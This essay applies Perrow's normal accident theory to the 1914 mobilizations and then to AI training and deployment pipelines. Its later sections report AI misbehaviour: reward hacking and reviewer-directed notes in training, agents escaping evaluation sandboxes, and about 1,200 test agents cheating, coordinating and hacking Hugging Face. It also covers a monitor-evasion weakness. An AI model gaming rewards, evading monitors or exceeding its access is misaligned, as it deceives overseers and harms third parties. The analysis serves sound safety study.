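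Germany is therefore the country where five days might have mattered most. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had just learned that Britain would probably fight, which by Levy's ranking turned a tolerable war into the worst outcome. Levy attributes his sudden effort to restrain Vienna to that news, while Trachtenberg stresses the Russian partial mobilization. News of both reached Berlin at nearly the same time, and he could easily have been responding to both. A pause would also have made it more likely that somebody told him about the planned attack on Liège, which according to Van Evera he, Admiral Tirpitz and possibly the Kaiser did not know about. But the generals would have feared Russia's expected strength in 1917 as much on 4 August as on 30 July.

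The Tsar had already shown that he would take a way out when he cancelled one order on his own initiative. His ministers would have needed Austria-Hungary to stop in Belgrade or earlier, and they would have needed to trust the pause. Sazonov wanted full mobilization partly because he feared that Germany would otherwise complete its preparations in secret. That fear was exaggerated, since the powers usually noticed each other's major measures within hours and a power that cheated would have gained little. But the Russians remembered detecting nothing in Galicia in 1912, and they would probably have kept preparing quietly and been caught.

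France would have changed least. Van Evera calls the French desire to prevent war tepid at best, and he cites a report that President Poincaré said on 29 July that it would be a pity to avoid war, because conditions would never be better. The remark is second-hand and so weak evidence, and the government also held its troops back from the frontier. Still, there is no sign that French ministers had a proposal and lacked only the time to make it.

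It is uncertain which way a five-day pause would have affected Britain. Grey could have used the time to bring his cabinet to a decision, and governments seldom decide on war in under a week. But the invasion of Belgium united the British, and there would have been no invasion during a pause. The cabinet might have spent the time arguing, and Berlin might have concluded that Britain would stay out after all.

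The pause would thus have helped only if the British position had become clearer, Bethmann Hollweg had prevailed over Moltke, and Vienna had then given way to Bethmann. Each of these could have happened, and a reasonable guess is that there was perhaps one chance in four or five of all three. Those odds are too low to say that the timetables caused the war, though a month later few people in Europe would have thought such a chance worth giving up.

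### The best case for lost control

People who hold that the leaders lost control can accept most of this, including that Austria-Hungary wanted its war and that Germany gambled. They can say that the leaders lost control late, after 29 July, when the German chancellor wanted a compromise and could not get one. Levy's finding that the options narrowed as the crisis went on fits this view well, and so does Herwig's, since a leader can deliberately choose the less bad of two bad options.

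Those who emphasize the plans also argue that the leaders' aims cannot be separated from them. German leaders wanted war in 1914 rather than 1917 largely because Russian railway building was cutting the time Russia needed to mobilize, and the German plan depended on beating France during that time. In Perrow's terms, Russia's slow mobilization gave the plan slack, and the new railways were reducing it. Bethmann Hollweg explained that once Russia mobilized, Germany could hardly sit and talk any longer, because it had to strike immediately to have any chance of winning. If the plan made German leaders fear Russia's faster mobilization, and that fear made them want war, then accounting for their aims first and asking what the plans add understates the plans' importance.

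This is a good argument about Germany. It treats tight coupling as a reason to fear the future over several years, and not only as a problem in the last days of July. It does not explain why Vienna wanted war, which had to do with Serbia. It also shows that the Germans could have removed the constraint. Röhl mentions that rewriting the railway timetable for the attack on France took some nine months when the army added new units. A different strategy would have taken longer to prepare, but the danger that the generals foresaw was about three years away.

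## How tightly AI deployment pipelines are coupled

The German general staff spent months rewriting a timetable it would run once, while a company that sells access to AI models runs its deployment pipeline continuously, with several models at different steps at once. Training a model takes months, but a change to the software that serves it to customers can take effect within minutes, so some steps may be more tightly coupled than others by Perrow's criteria. The most detailed evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each stopped parts of its pipeline and described what it had done.

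### The steps of a pipeline

A model first acquires general abilities through pretraining on a very large body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks in training environments, such as a programming problem with an automatic check, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model at a given moment.

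Testing starts before training ends. Staff and outside evaluators measure the model's abilities and try to make it misbehave. They test dangerous abilities, such as hacking, in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The company may also use the model internally before selling it, partly to help build the next one. At release, the company can switch every customer to the new version at once or begin with a small group. Automated monitors then look for misuse and unauthorized actions. If a fault appears, the company can correct the model or roll back to an earlier version. Other firms build their own products on the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, so an interruption at the AI company interrupts those products too.

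The table below applies Perrow's six characteristics of coupling, grouped into three questions. The entries are judgements, as they were for the armies.

| Step | Can it wait? | Can the order or method change? | What can absorb a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes, especially before it starts | Little during a run | Checkpoints |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, engineers can remove or replace environments | Checkpoints, review of environments |
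| Testing | Yes | Yes, tests can run in almost any order | Sandboxes |
| Release | Yes, a finished model keeps | Yes, all at once or in stages | A small first stage |
| Monitoring | No, it must keep up with the model | Somewhat | Automatic stops, staff on call |
| Update and rollback | Rarely, if users are suffering | Usually, by a correction or an earlier version | A stored earlier version |
| Dependent products | Depends on the customer | Only if the customer has prepared another model | Whatever the customer has built |

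AI deployment pipelines seem loosely coupled in how they tolerate delays, but more tightly coupled in how they handle faults, because nearly every buffer exists only if somebody built it, which Perrow counted as a mark of tight systems. *Accidents, Normal* offers no ready way to classify such cases. In 2001 Perrow mentioned software failures only in passing, among dangers that people were just beginning to recognize.

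### Stopping a training run

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in the summer of 2026. In July, agents running on its models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety policy calls Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the largest run restarted on 28 August.

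How OpenAI restarted its research is better evidence about coupling than the length of the pause. Immediately after the July incident, it stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. Some could resume under the new controls, and others needed changes first. Safety research moved to the more secure systems before other work. The Russian staff had said that it could not handle its military districts separately like this, because reservists from one district belonged to regiments in another. Training jobs share computers and staff, but stopping one job mostly frees both for the others.

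Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout the pause. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on both companies, argues that neither paused fully and that each stopped the parts of its pipeline it could not trust until precautions were in place. Anthropic released a model, Fable 5.1, around the time it described its own pause, and the commentator supposes that the model had finished training well before. If so, finished models served as inventory, which let Anthropic release a new product while part of its pipeline was stopped. Perrow's chemical plant has no such buffer because it has nowhere to store a half-finished product.

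OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Perrow's criterion for tight coupling is whether a step can wait at all, so cost alone doesn't make a system tightly coupled. OpenAI was trying to show that it took the incident seriously, so it had reason to stress the cost and delays, but no obvious reason to invent the restart dates.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, had meanwhile discovered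 a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every such weakness in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The evidence that OpenAI could pause training is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did enough during the pause.

According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted a model at the end of the pipeline on 28 September, stopping the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI had already paid for the training. A government has to keep feeding an army mobilized at the frontier and can't keep it there for long, but a shelved model costs almost nothing to store.

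### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's pauses covered more steps and began earlier. The table lists the main ones at both companies.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | About a month |
| July to August | OpenAI | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Several weeks |
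| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) also describes a rollback. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared, and changed the environments that had taught it.

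When a general staff halted a concentration in 1914, its trains stayed where they were, and getting them back to the depots took more trains. An AI developer can restore a model exactly from a checkpoint, but loses the computing done since. That loss grows with every day that a fault goes unnoticed. Anthropic did not detect the tendency of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to earn rewards without doing the assigned task until late in training. By then, returning to a clean checkpoint would have meant discarding much more work than if the company had caught the problem early.

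Detecting problems depends on reviewers, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic was running short of them. It was producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one the automatic checks flagged. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which might teach a model to conceal its thinking. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and re-certified the environments it had repaired. Checks during the freeze found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use.

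So the pipeline had plenty of time to spare but few people, and the company used the extra time to make up for the shortage of people. Even afterwards, reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm and left a flawed environment in training. Anyone who counts only the weeks a company could wait, and not how many environments its reviewers can check in a week, will overestimate its slack.

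Anthropic could also move people between jobs. From April it reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Researchers temporarily left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards. Perrow listed limited substitution of personnel as a sign of tight coupling, and by that measure the company was loosely coupled. Anthropic still overlooked evaluations by outside firms, where its models later gained unauthorized access to real systems because somebody had left an internet connection open. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence in those evaluations, the configuration of the test.

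After that discovery, Anthropic paused external hacking tests and its higher-risk RL environments. Most RL had resumed by 31 August, though some high-risk environments still needed human review. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November the company postponed pretraining for its next model, which had not yet begun, from that month to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most advanced ones. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research continued, and UA.News reports that this would make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it.

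### Faults that spread within minutes

Pausing is much harder once customers depend on a running service. On 14 July 2026, OpenAI changed how it routed web traffic to ChatGPT and accidentally sent too many users to a small part of the available capacity (OpenAI, 2026). Requests failed, and people could not sign in or start a conversation. OpenAI reversed the change, and the service recovered about 40 minutes after the trouble began.

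Spare capacity existed in that case, but the new routing did not use it. In another ChatGPT outage, there was too little spare capacity. A temporary disruption overloaded the system that checks whether requests come from authorized users, where OpenAI found "insufficient headroom in a critical authentication path". The software then retried failed requests, which added to the load. Engineers had to cut traffic, move some of it to healthier machines and let the system remember earlier authorizations for longer. These links are tightly coupled in Perrow's sense because a small disturbance reached users directly and only prepared remedies were quick enough to help.

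The link that OpenAI could do least about was outside the company. On 18 November 2025 a network provider, which OpenAI (2025) did not name, distributed a faulty configuration, and for about three hours some visitors to ChatGPT's website received an error. Traffic began to recover as soon as the provider rolled back its change, and nothing OpenAI did could have substituted for that rollback. The mobile apps and the API worked normally throughout because they reached OpenAI's models by a route the fault did not affect. Users with a phone therefore had a substitute for the website, though OpenAI had probably not designed the apps to serve as one.

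All three were faults in routing, capacity or configuration. They spread fast, but a page that fails to load is obvious, and the operator can usually restore the previous settings. A fault in a model's behaviour, such as starting to give dangerous advice, will probably take longer to notice because the service appears to be working. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, but it can't recall copies of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes information, once other people have downloaded or stolen them.

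Monitoring can shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. In OpenAI's new system for training and testing, detectors check a model as it produces text and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concerning event. For the most serious alerts, staff are then supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent could therefore keep acting for up to an hour, which is a long time for software. Anthropic's classifier for test environments blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This leaves no such gap but will also stop some harmless work. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors.

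The interruptions also affect customers. OpenAI warned that the monitors on the released Astra might sometimes stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to hacking and long-running agents. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for API customers the task stops. A firm that runs its invoicing or customer service on one model through the API therefore depends on a safety device that it can neither adjust nor override. It can keep a second supplier's model ready, but the instructions and checks it wrote for the first may not suit the second. Germany no longer had a plan for the east once it stopped maintaining it in 1913, and a backup model is likewise useful only if somebody keeps testing it.

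Slow updates cause trouble too. While testing its defences during the September pause, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many web systems use. The flaw could let an attacker run code on other people's machines. Somebody had corrected the root cause in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem, but no new version came out, so the systems that used Brotli went without the correction for months. The warning memo about relief valves before Three Mile Island also failed to reach the people who needed it in time, though in that case people knew about the danger.

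### A staged release, worked through

Suppose a company with 100 million users releases a faulty new version and withdraws it as soon as it notices the fault. It can give the version to everyone at once, or to 1 per cent of users on the first day, 10 per cent on the second and everyone from the third. The table below gives user-hours, which are the number of users with the faulty version multiplied by how long they have it. All the figures are assumptions for illustration.

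| Time until the company notices | Users reached, all at once | Users reached, in stages | User-hours, all at once | User-hours, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 100 million | 1 million | 600 million | 6 million |
| 30 hours | 100 million | 10 million | 3,000 million | 84 million |
| 54 hours | 100 million | 100 million | 5,400 million | 864 million |

A fault that takes six hours to notice reaches every user in an all-at-once release but only 1 per cent of them in a staged one. If the company takes 54 hours to notice, the fault reaches every user either way, although the staged release still cuts total exposure to about a sixth of the all-at-once figure. A stage helps most when it lasts longer than the company takes to notice a fault.

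The calculation depends on a fault being as easy to notice among 1 million users as among 100 million, which is not true of rare faults. Suppose the new version harms one user in a million each hour, and the company notices only after 600 complaints. With everyone on the new version, the complaints arrive at 100 an hour and the company notices after 6 hours. In the staged release it receives 24 on the first day, 240 on the second and the remaining 336 in the first three and a half hours of the third. It notices after about 51 hours, so staging has delayed the discovery without reducing the number of people harmed.

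Better monitoring changes the result. If the company can recognize the fault from 20 cases, it catches it after 12 minutes in an all-at-once release and after 20 hours in a staged one, while still in the first stage. Twenty people suffer before then in either case. If the rollback takes 40 minutes, as long as the July outage lasted, about 67 more people suffer in the all-at-once release and probably no more do in the staged one. A company that releases in stages without good monitoring may get much less protection than the percentages suggest.

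OpenAI staged access to Astra differently. It planned to give the model's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more people who defend computer systems. This limits who can misuse the abilities, but it is less useful for finding ordinary faults because hand-picked testers don't use a model the way the general public does.

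### Pressure from rivals

Perrow blamed accidents partly on production pressure, and wrote that competition pushes private operators to run risky systems "hotter, faster, bigger". Such pressure makes small failures more likely in any system. Among AI developers, it can also limit how long a pause lasts, because a company that stops may lose customers, staff and influence to one that continues.

Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause training, whatever its competitors did, if a model's abilities outran its means of controlling them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change was less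 of a reversal than it looked, because the old policy had always allowed for revision if other developers made no similar promise. Anthropic replaced the commitment with a published list of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic says it would look bad if it missed these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

A few months later, in November, Anthropic paused anyway, although it had given up its obligation to pause alone and no incident had forced it to. This is evidence against the idea that competition makes a lone pause impossible. It is weaker evidence about long pauses, since six weeks is short compared with the time it takes to develop a model.

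In September, Amodei (2026) had asked for more than voluntary restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that some useful agreements would need government support because they are legally difficult. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination would let companies take that time without giving up their commercial position. He did not use "pacing" to mean halting training. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, similarly described pacing in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) as labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than as a fixed delay.

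Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This resembles the reasoning of generals in 1914. But Amodei also described how competition can spread responsible practices, which he calls the Race to the Top. He said that when recruits chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies then became much more interested in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead on safety, and so draws others into both races. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

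### Whether a pause costs what a late mobilization cost

Postponing mobilization hurt a country only if its neighbours were mobilizing in the meantime. Similarly, delaying an AI model does not make the model itself worse, but it may be less valuable if rivals release something better first. Unlike with mobilization, engineers can also stop training halfway and resume from a checkpoint.

Van Evera's conditions for gaining by moving first (secrecy, a shift in the balance of forces, and territory to win) help show how closely the AI case resembles 1914. AI companies can keep secrets better than the armies could, since outsiders may not learn for months what a company is training or using internally. Amodei therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading company with access like that of employees, and he regards this as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

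A pause sets a company back further if a rival's lead compounds. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. A company that pauses for six weeks loses six weeks to a rival working at its ordinary speed, but the equivalent of twelve if the rival's newest model doubles that speed during the pause. The setback therefore grows as AI does more of the research, and a company that expects this has a reason to be the last to stop.

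Anthropic has tried to weaken this effect in its own development. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop later ones. Amodei recommends that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report on his essay. If a new generation took four months to develop, a 14-day wait would add at most about 12 per cent to that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add between half and three-quarters. The real delay would be shorter because people and older models would keep working during the wait. UNN attributes the gap between Anthropic's wait and the proposed legal one to investors and competitors. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments and says the waiting period may grow.

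The comparison between AI deployment and mobilization is weakest on territory. Joffre told his ministers that France would lose land with each day of delay, and an army had to fight to recover lost land. In ordinary commerce, a late company loses customers, who can come back when its next model is better. The comparison is stronger only if somebody could use a lead in AI to gain power that others could not take back, which is what Amodei fears from authoritarian states. Nobody can measure that danger today, just as the ministers could not check Joffre's estimate of how much land France would lose.

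The companies also responded to each other more slowly in 2026 than the powers did in 1914, and partly toward restraint instead of escalation. A few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Investors did not immediately punish Anthropic for pausing. Its shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading is poor evidence, and the price had fallen below its initial level the week before. OpenAI had proposed limits but had not matched the pause. Amodei says that Anthropic will extend its pause beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Extending it while rivals are releasing new models would be a harder test than the first six weeks.

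## Unexpected interactions in AI deployment

A pause gives a company time to repair faults it already understands. Perrow's theory is about faults that operators cannot understand as they happen, so how well it fits AI pipelines depends largely on how often their parts interact unexpectedly.

### Early uses of the theory for AI

By the mid-2010s several writers on autonomous weapons, including Borrie, had warned of the kind of accidents Perrow described. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, extended the warning to AI in general in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018). He gave four reasons to expect such accidents. Trained networks are opaque, and nobody can prove in advance how one will behave or test it against every real situation. When AI systems are connected to large networks or compete with one another, as in high-frequency trading, they act too fast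 for people to stop every error in time. The people who build them have objectives besides safety, such as meeting a release deadline. Competition also tempts companies to release barely tested systems.

Opacity and speed correspond roughly to Perrow's complexity and coupling. The other two factors make small failures more likely, as production pressure does in Perrow's account. Maas added that opacity may keep operators from learning from near misses, because they may not recognize them. He also applied Perrow's point about safeguards causing accidents to AI, since an automatic fail-safe is one more part that can fail without anyone noticing.

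Maas allowed for exceptions. A court that uses an algorithm to help with sentencing acts slowly enough for people to catch an error. Hospitals and transport operators share an interest in safety, so they may exchange lessons even when they compete. His remedies, which he called largely speculative, included loosening the coupling, limiting a system's speed or autonomy, and varying designs so that one fault does not affect them all. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeated his four factors and suggested limiting how far AI is built into important functions.

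Maas stretched the theory in one place, by listing the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among the disasters it had helped to explain, although Perrow had excluded that accident. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) followed Perrow more closely and excluded disasters caused by bad management. An AI failure can likewise look like a normal accident when its cause is ordinary bad management.

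Maas did not go through Perrow's eight signs of complexity one by one. The entries below are judgements, like those for the armies.

| Sign of complexity | In an AI pipeline |
|---|---|
| Proximity | Unrelated customers' requests run on the same servers |
| Common-mode connections | One model or one software service supports many products |
| Interconnected subsystems | One model's output becomes another's input |
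| Limited substitutions | Instructions written for one model may not suit another |
| Feedback loops | Software retries failed requests and adds to an overload |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Settings for routing, load and precision can each change an answer |
| Indirect information | Staff judge quality from test scores and complaints |
| Limited understanding | Nobody can fully explain why a model gives a particular answer |

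All eight signs are present, and limited understanding is the most pronounced. But most large software systems would show several of them, so the signs alone cannot establish how complex a pipeline is.

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) propose that an analyst rate the coupling and complexity around an AI component from 1 to 5, then estimate whether people could intervene in time. That estimate depends on how long an output takes to have an effect, how much of the system's state people can see, how often they look, and how easily they can correct a fault. The analyst repeats the exercise for everything the AI can affect, because one signal may move a valve and also change a chemical reaction downstream. The ratings are subjective, and Williams and Yampolskiy concede that an interaction may look complex to a novice and linear to an experienced operator.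 The four questions about intervention are more useful because an analyst can answer them with dates and records.

### High reliability theory

Some researchers answered Perrow by studying organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues looked at aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and the electricity grid. High reliability theory is the claim that such organizations have habits that others can learn. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, applied the theory to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) and described five of these habits.

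- Preoccupation with failure: staff study every near miss, and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify: the organization hires people with different training so that they will interpret the same event in different ways.
- Sensitivity to operations: a small group always knows the current state of the system and checks whether its behaviour has an explanation.
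- Commitment to resilience: teams practise improvising in response to surprises.
- Under-specified structures: anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of an anomaly spreads widely in the hope of reaching someone who understands it.

Dietterich concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot work this way. His example was face recognition. In 15 trials at public events, police in South Wales correctly identified 234 wanted people and received 2,451 false alarms, so about nine alerts in ten were wrong. Staff in a control room can check each alert, but an officer wearing a camera and facing someone who may be armed cannot. Dietterich also proposed that AI systems watch the human team for overconfidence and complacency and have the power to stop operations, which would add another interacting control of the kind Maas warned about.

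Normal accident theorists doubt that good habits are enough to prevent accidents. Perrow thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled require an organization to centralize and decentralize at once, which he considered impossible. High reliability theorists reply that an organization can instil common goals and training from the centre and leave decisions to the people on the spot. Sagan's findings about backup devices and misreported failures in the nuclear forces support Perrow's view.

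Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile high reliability theory with Perrow's normal accident theory by taking time into account. Staff gradually depart from written procedures to save effort, and nothing bad happens for years. Then an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely, and they are no longer prepared to do so. High reliability theory describes the organization before this drift, and Perrow's theory describes it afterwards.

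The reconciliation is sensible, but it makes high reliability theory hard to refute, since any organization that has an accident can be said to have stopped being highly reliable. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, because an accident that is inevitable in the long run may never happen in practice. If a plant has a one in 10,000 chance of an accident each year and runs for 40 years, its chance of ever having one is about 0.4 per cent.

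AI companies also differ from the organizations these researchers studied, which knew their technology well and allowed only limited trial and error with it. An AI company may replace its main product several times a year, and it learns much of what it knows about each version by running it.

### Risks that somebody knew about

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) question whether disasters are surprising. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger, but that social, political and economic reasons kept the organizations from acting. The title plays on *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars, and AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs.

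Kroll and colleagues use Silicon Valley Bank as an example. Its risk department ran a stress test that showed its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, then changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Kroll and colleagues see similar habits in AI companies, which treat a model's benchmark scores as evidence that a whole product is safe and skip checks to stay on schedule.

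They also cite Perrow approvingly for the point that components which work correctly can interact in unforeseen ways and make a system unsafe. This seems to conflict with the claim that people knew the risks, and they use Chernobyl to illustrate both. The two claims are compatible if different people each knew part of the risk and nobody combined what they knew. An organization may then be able to foresee an interaction that still surprises everyone in it, which complicates Perrow's test of whether designers and operators could have anticipated what happened.

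Kroll and colleagues value the habits of highly reliable organizations but doubt that a company can simply install a safety culture. An official critic who lacks independence or influence only makes a decision look well examined. Letting staff raise concerns prevents an accident only if the organization has agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive.

Much of the other recent work concerns AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) develops failure scenarios for smart electricity grids and social welfare. These scenarios are useful for planning but are not evidence that such failures happen. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains how one agent's error becomes the next agent's input, creating chains of mistakes that people struggle to detect. *Risks and Controls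 for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes miscoordination, such as a botched handover, from propagation, in which a wrong belief or a malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent. In these accounts, problems mostly spread through connections that people set up deliberately.

### Three faults in August 2025

In August 2025 some users of Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse, and for weeks Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the worse answers to three separate bugs in the software that runs the models.

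On 5 August the routing software began sending some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long documents. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing that misrouted many more requests, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

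On 25 August a misconfiguration caused some servers to occasionally produce absurd words, such as Thai or Chinese ones in an answer to an English question. At about the same time, Anthropic released new code for choosing each word, which exposed a bug that had existed for months.

The hidden bug comes closest to Perrow's idea of an unexpected interaction. A model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software then picks from the likeliest. Several chips share this work. Some were calculating more precisely than others, so their results for the likeliest word occasionally differed, and the software dropped that word. Anthropic noticed the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the difference in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had been masking a fault in a shortcut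 for finding the likeliest words, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. This fault came and went depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were switched on, so investigating it could change its behavior.

Several parts had failed, and some of the failures interacted. The workaround had hidden the faulty shortcut, and the load change made the routing error much worse. The three bugs did not cause one another, and Anthropic does not claim that they hid one another, but each produced different symptoms on different machines at different rates. Together they looked like random variation, which made them hard to diagnose. Perrow's example of the failed heat exchanger involves the same difficulty.

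Experienced engineers know that removing an old workaround can expose a hidden fault, but nobody seems to have foreseen this particular result. The usual protections missed it too. Anthropic gave new software to a small group first, but its tests were too imprecise to detect a slight decline, and the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Each of these arrangements is reasonable, and the model's ability to recover helps users, but they all made the faults harder to find.

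The routing error affected few people for 24 days before the load change spread it, so Anthropic had plenty of time to act. The company began deploying a correction on 4 September, 30 days after the error appeared, and the correction took another two weeks to reach every platform. OpenAI undid its own routing mistake in July 2026 in about 40 minutes, because users could not sign in and the failure was obvious.

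Perrow would probably have called the 2025 case an incident, since the damage was limited to poorer answers. On his chart it belongs nearer to the university than to the reactor, because it involved many surprising interactions but left time to sort them out. Anthropic had a reason to favor this explanation, since some users suspected it of lowering quality to save computing power, which it firmly denied. But its account includes enough embarrassing technical detail to be credible.

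### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked it while taking a test of their hacking ability. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

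METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

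The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and METR found that some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Many agents had obtained the hidden string by cheating, but believed that the scoring software would also check how they got it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved any score. The operators at Three Mile Island also did harm because they misunderstood the situation, although they were trying to protect the reactor.

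The agents could communicate because their sandboxes all used one service for installing software, a common-mode connection in Perrow's terms. The tanker Dauntless Colocotronis exploded when oil reached the engine room by a path that nobody had designed. The agents built their path themselves, from a service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. If 1,200 agents are properly isolated, no two can affect each other, but once they share a board, about 719,000 pairs can (1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2).

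OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, agents that persisted for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. One of the investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The scale and organization of the attack seem to have surprised everyone, but the factors behind it had been visible for weeks.

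| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the board's significance |
| 27 June | A monitor flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made the shared service fail, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and closed the routes it had found |
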